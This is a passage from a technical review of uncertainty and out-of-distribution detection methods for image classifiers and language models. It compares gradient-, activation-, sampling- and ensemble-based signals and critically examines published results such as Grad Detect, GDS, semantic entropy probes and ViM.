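The score also depends on m, the number of directions to remove. If m is 0 in the two-input unit, the familiar input (2, 0) scores 2, not far below the 3.6 for (2, 3). If m is 2, both score 0. Setting m too low keeps directions that the data constrain, which causes false alarms, and setting it too high removes free directions, which causes misses.

Memory also limits how many directions can be used, because each direction has one number per parameter. The CelebA network had 1.37 million parameters, so the 3,000 directions that Madras and colleagues used contain about 4 billion numbers. Adding directions improved the results on some of the four pairs but not on others, and Madras and colleagues could not explain why.

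Later researchers found practical rules for small models. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) studied a network that recognises phases of a quantum system. They increased m until the scores stopped changing much, at m = 12. When they scrambled some test inputs, all the scrambled inputs had elevated scores, while a score based on the loss missed some of them.

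Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues chose m by looking for a gap between large and small curvatures (*Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, 2025). On a simple dataset of flowers, their score correlated at 0.86 with the spread of 20 separately trained circuits.

Larger networks may have no such gap. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, report that curvature falls roughly exponentially from one direction to the next. They compress the directions so that more fit in the same memory. When memory was tight, the extra directions improved OOD detection more than compression errors harmed it.

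Miani and colleagues also point out that the Laplace approximation weights directions similarly but more gradually. A local ensemble gives each direction a weight of 0 or 1, while the Laplace approximation gives it a weight of 1/(λ + α), where λ is the curvature in that direction and α is the strength of the prior. With λ = 400 for w₁, λ = 0 for w₂ and α = 1, the weights are 1/401 and 1. Researchers using the Laplace approximation have to choose α instead of m.

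Some recent work casts doubt on whether detectors need the curvature of the training loss. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes a method that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same weight. On OOD benchmarks, this method did better than the standard last-layer Laplace approximation. Its variance is the squared norm of the output gradient, which doesn't distinguish directions that the data constrained from those they left free. Either that distinction matters little on these benchmarks, or the usual estimates of curvature are too poor to capture it.

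FOLD, Park and colleagues' curvature-based detector, doesn't use the curvature of the training loss either. Its average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.872, compared with 0.862 for KNN. With its one setting chosen using only familiar images, FOLD averaged 0.862, the same as KNN.

### Would unlimited data remove the warning?

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. With unlimited familiar data, they reason, the parameters would become certain, so there would be no epistemic uncertainty about any input, including unfamiliar ones.

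The two-input unit shows where the argument holds. With the same prior and noise as before, the variances change as follows:

| Training examples at (2, 0) | Variance at (2, 0) | Variance at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.0001 |

The uncertainty about w₁ disappears, but the uncertainty about w₂ remains because no amount of data with x₂ = 0 can constrain w₂. Adding familiar data therefore makes (2, 3) stand out more.

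The argument does apply if x₂ varies even slightly in training. Suppose x₂ is independent of x₁, with mean 0 and variance 0.01. On average, 100 examples add 1 to the precision of w₂, which halves its contribution to the variance at (2, 3) to 4.5. With 10,000 examples, the contribution falls to about 0.09. The unit has then learned the effect of x₂ well enough to extrapolate, so its epistemic uncertainty about the output is low at (2, 3), even though the input is unfamiliar, with x₂ 30 standard deviations from its training mean.

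Li and colleagues also tested their argument on images. They took activations from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained a new last layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied the Laplace approximation to that layer. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection worsened until it was close to an ordinary classifier's.

This is good evidence against relying on uncertainty about the last layer, but weaker evidence against epistemic uncertainty in general. The experiment treats all the earlier layers as certain. It also scores images by their highest softmax probability, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with label uncertainty.

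Like the last layer's gradient, uncertainty about the last layer's weights can't recover a property that earlier layers dropped. If w₂ is fixed at 0 and the only uncertain weight is a final one that multiplies the activation, the output variance after 100 examples is about 0.01 for both (2, 0) and (2, 3). If w₂ were uncertain too, (2, 3) would have a higher variance than (2, 0), but only if x₂ still reaches the layer that contains w₂.

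## Do gradients and uncertainty estimates add anything in language models?

Researchers who compute gradients and uncertainty estimates for language models mostly want to predict which answers are wrong, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. The two tasks overlap because a model is more likely to be wrong about a topic its training data barely covered. But it can also be wrong about a familiar topic, for example by repeating a popular myth.

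### How Grad Detect works

Grad Detect, the method of Kamat and colleagues, predicts whether a language model's answer to a question is correct. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the question followed by a fixed reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the gradient of the loss for that reply. Keep the gradient for one set of weights in each layer.
2. Do the same for many labelled questions. Average the gradients separately for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer. These averages are the reference gradients.
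3. For a new question, compute the cosine between its gradient and each reference gradient, layer by layer.
4. Feed the cosines to a small classifier, which makes the prediction.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, and its reference gradients are (1, 0) for correct answers and (0.6, 0.8) for incorrect ones. If a new question's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity is 0.80 with the first and 0.96 with the second, so the comparison in this layer suggests a wrong answer. Grad Detect uses only the gradient's direction, unlike GradNorm, which used only its size.

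Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams), PopQA (obscure people and things) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the range of AUROC across the eleven models on TriviaQA. Self-consistency measures how often five sampled answers agree, and semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

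| Method | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.61–0.68 |
| Probe on last-layer activations | 0.69–0.77 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect also predicted whether a model would answer at all, with 94% to 99% accuracy. This prediction may not require gradients, because a model that is about to decline may give "Unfortunately" a high probability. Kamat and colleagues don't compare Grad Detect with that probability.

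### Does Grad Detect beat activations?

Kamat and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that gradients contain information about correctness that activations lack, mainly because they compare Grad Detect with a weak activation probe. The probe uses only the last layer, while Grad Detect uses all of them, and the best layer for detecting truth varies by task. The probe also did worse than the highest softmax probability in all eleven models, although Kamat and colleagues write in the text that it did better. The last layer's activations determine the softmax probabilities, so a good probe on that layer should do at least nearly as well.

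A fairer test would apply the same four steps to activations, using average activations for correct and incorrect answers, cosines for every layer and the same classifier. The paper doesn't include this test.

Some of Grad Detect's cosines are close to comparisons of activations. In the last layer, if the fixed reply is a single token, the cosine between two questions' gradients equals the cosine between the activations entering the chosen weights times the cosine between the error signals. Only the gradients in earlier layers require a full backward pass.

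The results for separate layers are also hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal. The first five layers alone keep 96% to 97% of the full accuracy. Both percentages are inflated because they count the 50% accuracy that guessing would get on this test, which has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. For the smallest Qwen model, the full method is 25.0 points better than guessing, the last five layers 24.2 and the first five 22.8. The layers therefore mostly repeat the same signal. The early layers' error signals have passed back through all the later layers, so this doesn't mean that the early layers already contain information about whether the answer will be right.

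It is also unclear how well Grad Detect works on new questions. Kamat and colleagues used half of the questions for the reference gradients and the other half to train the classifier, and they describe no separate test set. They take similar accuracy on the four question sets as evidence that the method generalises, but they don't report applying a detector built on one set to another. Many activation probes that had looked good did worse when researchers tested them this way.

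The paper's text reports that Grad Detect beats semantic entropy by 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy, but its table shows a lead of 3 to 6. Grad Detect also has the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same dataset, while semantic entropy uses no labels.

### Detecting text that the model has seen

Predicting whether a text was in a model's training data is a more direct test of familiarity. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients for this in a method called GDS. GDS doesn't need an artificial target, because the text already contains the right next token at every step.

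GDS attaches small extra matrices to the model, using a standard fine-tuning technique called LoRA, and computes the gradient for these matrices without changing them. It then summarises each matrix's gradient with eight numbers, which measure how large the gradient is, how concentrated it is in a few entries, and how far the largest entries are from the centre of the matrix. Finally, it trains a small classifier on these numbers to predict whether a text was in the training data.

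To see how gradients change as a text becomes familiar, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-7B on book passages it had not seen, going through them seven times. The updates became smaller and more concentrated. This is good evidence that familiarity affects gradients, because the passages stayed the same while the model changed. But seven passes over a small collection probably make a text much more familiar than ordinary pretraining does.

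They then trained GDS on 30% of each of several collections and tested it on the rest. Across five models and four collections, AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99. Much of this probably comes from differences between the old and new texts other than whether the model had seen them:

- In a collection of Wikipedia passages called WikiMIA, the unseen texts all date from 2023. Deleting the years from the text lowered the AUROC for LLaMA-7B from 0.96 to 0.84.
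- In a collection of book passages, three of the models usually found the unseen books easier to predict than the ones labelled as training data. The AUROC of a score based on predictability was only 0.22 to 0.29. GDS scored 0.99 on the same books, so it may have learned to tell the two groups of books apart by style or subject.
- The MIMIR benchmark uses seen and unseen texts that are more alike. GDS scored 0.57 to 0.59 there on web pages and 0.63 to 0.65 on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia, a score that looks only at the least likely tokens did about as well (0.63 to 0.68) without any training. GDS still reached 0.88 to 0.92 on computer code.

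GDS also transferred poorly between datasets. A classifier trained on scientific papers scored 0.66 on WikiMIA, and one trained on WikiMIA scored 0.68 on the papers. A classifier trained on both reached 0.95, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that GDS captures general patterns of familiarity. But that classifier could equally have learned a separate shortcut for each collection.

One of the eight numbers, the horizontal distance of entries from the centre of the matrix, makes shortcuts more likely. This distance has no obvious connection with familiarity, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. But the order is fixed within a given model, so the distance can reflect which units a text activates, and therefore what the text is about. Removing this number harmed GDS more than removing any other.

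GDS outperformed the other methods in most of these tests, but none of those methods was a probe on activations. The study therefore shows that gradients contain some information about familiarity, but it does not show that activations lack it.

### Reading a concept and changing it

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared gradients and activations directly, but on concepts chosen in advance rather than on unfamiliar inputs. Its 15 tasks covered gender, emotion, race, religion, the language of a text, facts about places, pronoun grammar and simple patterns such as repetition. It used ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

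For gender, for example, they took sentences in which the next word could be "she" or "he" and computed the average difference between the two versions, once in the activations and once in the gradients. Each difference gives a direction. They then tested how well each direction identified the concept in new sentences (detection), and how much adding it to the model's activations or parameters changed the probability of the word (intervention).

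Activations were best for detection and gradients for intervention. When Drechsel and Herbold added directions to the activations, a direction found from gradients had about twice the effect of one found from activations. This makes sense because a gradient measures how a change inside the network would change its output.

The detector may partly be recognising the word "she" or "he", because Drechsel and Herbold read the activations at that word. They did so because the two versions of a sentence are identical, and have identical activations, until the word appears. They computed gradients one step earlier, with the word as the target. The study supports using activations to detect a concept that the model already represents, but it doesn't test what happens when the model lacks the feature that an input needs.

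### Semantic entropy

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so its token probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even if the model gives almost no probability to any other city. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty about the answer's meaning instead.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) computes semantic entropy by sampling ten answers to a question. A second language model checks each pair of answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. Each group's share of the answers serves as its probability, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these probabilities. It is 0.80 if seven answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Naples, and 0 if all ten mean Paris.

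Sampling several answers can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with almost total certainty, but gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. Sampling from the same probabilities would almost always give D, so the five answers must have come from different settings, such as ones that add randomness. The example therefore shows that the model's answer was unstable, but not that the model was uncertain under the original settings.

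### Can a probe replace the samples?

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer. They sampled answers to the training questions, labelled each question as having high or low semantic entropy, and fitted the probes to those labels. This training doesn't require knowing the right answers.

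The probes usually distinguished high semantic entropy from low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked nearly as well on activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of this success came from a shortcut. On a set of biomedical questions, a probe for Llama 2 7B could do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low entropy.

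Another experiment is harder to explain by shortcuts. Kossen and colleagues gave the model a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

The semantic entropy probes also helped predict wrong answers on topics that were new to the probe, though not necessarily to the language model. Kossen and colleagues compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds did about equally well on the question sets used for training. On sets left out of training, the semantic entropy probes' average AUROC was 2 to 10 percentage points higher, depending on the language model. One likely reason is that a probe trained on correctness can learn which topics in its training data the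 language model tends to answer correctly, which doesn't help with new topics.

Sampling ten answers still worked better than the probes, but the experiments suggest that the activations already contain much of what sampling measures. In this method, the uncertainty estimate mainly provides better labels for training an activation probe.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that sampling can't, in principle, reveal anything that isn't in the activations. The activations determine the model's token probabilities, which determine how often it gives each answer. Sampling may still be much easier to use in practice.

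They tested this by training classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from 20 sampled answers, then adding token probabilities and finally activations as inputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 and then to 0.908. For two other models, the total gain was less than 0.02. Every classifier that used activations also used the samples, so the test doesn't show how well activations would do alone.

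Kamat and colleagues report 0.86 for Grad Detect on the same model and dataset. Compared with the figures above, this suggests that a trained classifier can match Grad Detect without gradients, though the comparison is rough because the two studies labelled answers differently.

### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example with five identical wrong answers and argues that semantic entropy misses epistemic uncertainty. It proposes estimating uncertainty from the logits instead, because softmax discards their overall level when it turns them into probabilities.

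Models make many such errors on TruthfulQA because it asks about common myths, which they learn from human text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on this dataset, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on activations. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy on average than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily. Liang and colleagues similarly found that activations added most to the other signals when the model was confidently wrong.

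Repeated errors also occur when a question depends on information that the model has never had. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studies questions that can't be answered reliably without a definition, as when a contract gives an ordinary word a special meaning. Without the definition, models repeated the same errors, and disagreement among ten samples was a poor indicator of them. One system's own confidence scores only weakly separated its errors from its correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.66 on three collections. The same scores worked well once the system had the definition.

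This resembles the problem of missing features in image classifiers. The system interprets the word using a meaning it has already learned, and nothing in its answers shows that the meaning is wrong. The study tests only answers and confidence scores, so the activations might still contain a sign that something is missing.

Some researchers try to measure epistemic uncertainty with a single model. One method, described in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, include the earlier answers in the prompt, and measure how strongly the answers depend on one another. A model that is guessing may copy the answers that the prompt attributes to others, but these should not change the response of a model that has learned the correct answer. However, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) note in *Complementing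 Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the reported benefits come mainly from questions with several correct answers.

### Comparing different models

Hamidieh and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by asking other models the same question. Training several large models for this purpose would cost too much, so they use existing ones of similar size from different companies. Their score is:

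epistemic uncertainty = similarity among the model's own answers − similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

Suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If a model always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the similarity among its own answers is 1, so sampling from it repeatedly doesn't reveal the error. If another model always says Canberra, the similarity between the two models' answers is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1. If the other model also says Sydney, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the error goes undetected, as it does when all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake.

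Across ten tasks, Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of answers on which the models were most consistent, epistemic uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On its own, it detected wrong answers less well than ordinary self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks, so they added the two scores. With ten samples in total for each method, the sum raised AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

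The gains were small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers, but another reason is probably that models trained on similar text repeat the same myths. The score also works badly for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot.

Unlike the other signals here, a different model's answers can't be calculated from the first model's activations. They add new information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong, but not about whether the input is unfamiliar.

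### What the methods cost

Kamat and colleagues timed several methods on a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Time per question | Relative to one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 45 ms | 1 |
| Highest softmax probability | 47 ms | 1.04 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 68 ms | 1.5 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 92 ms | 2.0 |
| Self-consistency, five answers | 225 ms | 5 |
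| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 450 ms | 10 |

A probe on activations adds almost nothing to the forward pass, and this includes the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues.

The times for the sampling methods are exact multiples of 45 ms, so they seem to be based on one forward pass per sampled answer, but a model needs a forward pass for every token it writes. Ten answers still take about ten times as much computation as one. Grad Detect, however, runs on a short fixed reply, so its extra computation would be a smaller share of the total when the model writes a long answer.

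Building Grad Detect takes longer than using it. Kamat and colleagues needed two to four hours to process 1,000 questions for a model of the same size, or about 7 to 14 seconds per question. GDS is also slow, taking 1,001 ms to score one text with LLaMA-7B, compared with 70 ms for a score based on the text's predictability.

Grad Detect and GDS also need access to the model's parameters, and probes need access to its activations. Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually provide neither. Semantic entropy and comparisons between models need only the text of the answers.

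## Does combining signals work better than using one?

A signal complements the activations only if it contains information about familiarity that they don't already provide. Similarly, combining two detectors helps only if one catches unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. Suppose two detectors each miss three of ten unfamiliar inputs, and the pair flags an input if either one does. If both miss the same three inputs, the pair still misses all three.

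| Detectors | Unfamiliar inputs missed |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 8, 9, 10 |
| A and B together | 1, 2, 3 |
| A and C together | none |

If signals B and C are equally accurate, but only C fails on different inputs from signal A, then only C helps when combined with A. Combining A and C may also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, and they never flag the same ones, then flagging an input whenever either signal does would wrongly flag 10%. A fair comparison would loosen A's threshold until A alone also flags 10% of familiar inputs, which might catch some of the unfamiliar inputs it had missed.

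### A test for complementarity

A signal can outperform activations without adding information they lack. Kamat and colleagues call gradients complementary to activations, but Grad Detect may have outperformed their weak activation probe only because it makes better use of the same information.

Combining two scores can also help when both are calculated from the same activations, because each score leaves out some of the information in them. For example, ElAraby and colleagues calculate GROOD's gradient from the activations, so adding it might improve a simple activation score, but not a detector that already uses all the information in the activations.

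A direct test would train one detector on activations, one on gradients or uncertainty estimates, and one on both. All three should have access to the same layers and be equally able to learn complicated patterns. Otherwise the joint detector might win because it is larger, or because its gradients come from a layer that the activation detector doesn't have access to. Averaging two imperfect detectors often improves results, so researchers should also compare the joint detector with a combination of two activation detectors. The test should use kinds of input that weren't used to train the detectors or choose their settings.

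No study seems to have run this whole test on activations and parameter gradients. The closest is an experiment by Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*. They studied networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs, and trained the same kind of classifier on different signals to tell correct boxes from false ones. They used three sets of signals:

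- The gradient signals summarise the gradients of the last layers, with the network's own prediction as the target.
- The dropout signals measure how much a box changes over 30 runs, each of which switches off random units.
- The output signals describe the overlapping boxes that the network proposed for the same object.

The table gives AUROC on two collections of everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC and COCO) and one of driving scenes (KITTI).

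| Signals | PASCAL VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| Gradients | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| Dropout | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| Outputs | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| Dropout and outputs | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.984 |
| All three sets | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.986 |

Adding gradients to the other two sets raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.007. Using all three sets made a bigger practical difference for pedestrians in the driving scenes. When the system could miss at most 50 of 1,152 pedestrians, it made about 1,200 false detections using the network's own confidence, 600 to 700 using gradients or dropout alone, and about 450 using all three sets.

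However, this experiment tests failure prediction on familiar kinds of photograph, not OOD detection. It also includes no classifier trained on activations, so the gradients may have added only what such a classifier would have found. *GIT* (2023) reports a similar result for object detection, where combining gradients with measures of how the output changes when the image is altered usually matched or beat the better of the two used alone.

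### Different blind spots in language models

*Grounding Probes* (2026) compares activations, another signal and both together, but for detecting hallucinations. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.894, a separate detector that reads the text had 0.864, and a weighted average of their scores had 0.924. The probe was much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746), while the text detector was slightly better when the task was to turn data into text (0.897 against 0.880).

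This is good evidence that the two detectors make different mistakes. But the probe's overall AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task, so part of its success may come from recognising the task, as with ReDeEP. The text detector is itself a trained network, so we can infer little about gradients or uncertainty estimates from this result.

Uncertainty estimates can complement each other too. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), semantic entropy was zero for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the dataset. Among questions with zero semantic entropy, token probabilities still showed more uncertainty for hallucinated answers than for other answers on six of seven datasets. But if a model repeats a wrong answer and gives its tokens high probability, both signals miss the error.

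Researchers can find redundant signals by removing them one at a time. *SpatialUQ* (2026) does this with four signals that together predict a chest X-ray classifier's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.832. Removing the classifier's confidence lowers AUROC by only 0.001, because entropy provides nearly the same information. Removing either of two other signals lowers it by 0.005 or 0.007. On ImageNet, however, confidence was the most useful signal, so a signal that is redundant for one classifier may matter for another.

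### ViM and other hybrid scores

Some OOD detectors combine activations with outputs. GradNorm does this by multiplying an activation norm by an output term, and COSTARR by comparing both activations and their weighted products with a class average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, add a measure of unusual activations to the logits. ViM stands for virtual-logit matching, and it has three steps:

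1. Apply PCA to the training activations. For a new image, measure the length of the part of its activations that lies outside the main directions. This length is the residual.
2. Multiply the residual by a constant to get a "virtual logit". The constant makes the average virtual logit in training equal to the average largest logit.
3. Add the virtual logit to the real ones as an extra class and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the unfamiliarity score.

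For example, suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives a familiar image and an unfamiliar one the same logits, 2 and 0, so the logits alone can't separate them. Suppose also that the constant is 2. If the familiar image has a residual of 0.5, its virtual logit is 1 and its score is 0.24. If the unfamiliar image has a residual of 2, its virtual logit is 4 and its score is 0.87.

ViM ranks images in the same order as the virtual logit minus the energy score, so it amounts to a sum of an activation score and an output score. Wang and colleagues tested it on BiT, an ImageNet classifier. The table gives AUROC.

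| Score | OpenImage-O (varied objects) | Textures | iNaturalist (wildlife) | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.636 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 |

ViM outperformed both the residual alone and the energy score alone on all four collections, so the two signals complement each other in this network. On iNaturalist, two other methods did better than ViM, and the best scored 0.930. Wang and colleagues suggest that the residual contributed little there because iNaturalist's wildlife photographs had the smallest average residual of the four collections.

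Li and colleagues found less consistent gains when they tested hybrid scores on more networks. They rescaled the Mahalanobis and softmax scores and added them. The sum beat both scores for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. With vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, it performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance or worse than it.

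Li and colleagues argue that hybrid scores can't fix the underlying problem, because images with the same activations also have the same logits. This is right, but hybrid scores can also fail for another reason. A sum gives each score a fixed weight, so adding a poor score to a good one can give worse results than the good score alone, even if the poor score contains some extra information.

Scores also have different ranges and distributions, so a plain average may mostly reflect one score. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) proposes converting each score into a p-value, which is the share of familiar inputs that look at least as unusual by that score. It then combines the p-values and corrects for scores that tend to rise and fall together. Without the correction, combining detectors like A and B would count the same evidence twice.

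### Choosing a combination

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched for good combinations among 28 OOD scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. They found that some scores were complementary and others redundant, and that using more than four gave almost no further benefit.

The table gives AUROC for one of their methods, which rescales up to four scores and multiplies them. For the third column, they chose the combination using some images from the OOD test collections. For the last column, they used a separate collection of outliers to draw up a shortlist.

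| Familiar and OOD images | Best single score | Chosen with test collections | Shortlisted with other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), near-OOD | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.866 |
| ImageNet (200 classes), far-OOD | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.926 |

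The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 held up with the other outliers. On ImageNet, the near-OOD gain shrank and the far-OOD gain disappeared. Even the results in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because Novello and colleagues still used images from the test collections to choose from the shortlist.

Nearly all of the 28 scores use only one network's activations and outputs, and none uses a parameter gradient. The gains from combining them therefore mostly show that a single score leaves some of the information in the activations unused, not that detectors need a different kind of signal.

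A classifier could instead learn how much weight to give each signal, but it would need examples of unfamiliar inputs. If those examples were textures, it would probably rely on the residual. In the ViM experiments, the residual averaged 8.16 for textures but only 4.65 for wildlife photographs, so the classifier might miss many of the photographs. Wang and colleagues note the same problem with ViM's constant, which is easy to adjust for one kind of OOD image but hard for all kinds at once.

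### Training on unfamiliar examples

Outlier exposure trains the network itself on examples of unfamiliar inputs. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give every class the same probability when an image is an outlier. This could make both its activations and its outputs more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, it became better at detecting most collections of new classes. It did not improve on handwritten digits, probably because they look very different from the photographs it had used as outliers. It also became over 10% less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, as in blurred or noisy photographs, apparently because it had been trained to be unsure about a wide range of images.

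The choice of outliers matters a lot. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC on six OOD collections from 0.944 to 0.986. It worked less well on larger photographs. The table shows this for the easier sets of new classes.

| Outliers used in training | New ImageNet classes | New bird species |
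|---|---|---|
| None | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| Photographs of places | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| 15 million varied photographs | 0.794 | 0.752 |

In the same study, detection got worse the farther the outliers were from the OOD test images, so the near-perfect results on small photographs probably depended on outliers that resembled the test images.

Another approach adds an "unseen" class to the classifier for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network correctly labelled bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

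### Is a partial gain enough?

A defender of these methods can reply that a detector doesn't have to catch every possible input to be useful. A factory may know which defects are common, and the operator of a traffic camera can expect a dirty lens. Both can collect examples and choose a combination of signals that detects these problems. Li and colleagues accept that using examples from an unseen class can work if they represent future inputs, but consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new things.

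Broader training data may also improve both signals. Wang and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and BiT, which was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the energy score, average AUROC on the four OOD collections was 0.949 for the transformer and 0.785 for BiT. With the residual, it was 0.929 for the transformer and 0.841 for BiT. Combining the signals mattered much less with the transformer, where ViM led the best other method by 0.002, compared with 0.043 with BiT. The two networks also differ in design, and the transformer's pretraining data covered the classes in ImageNet-O.
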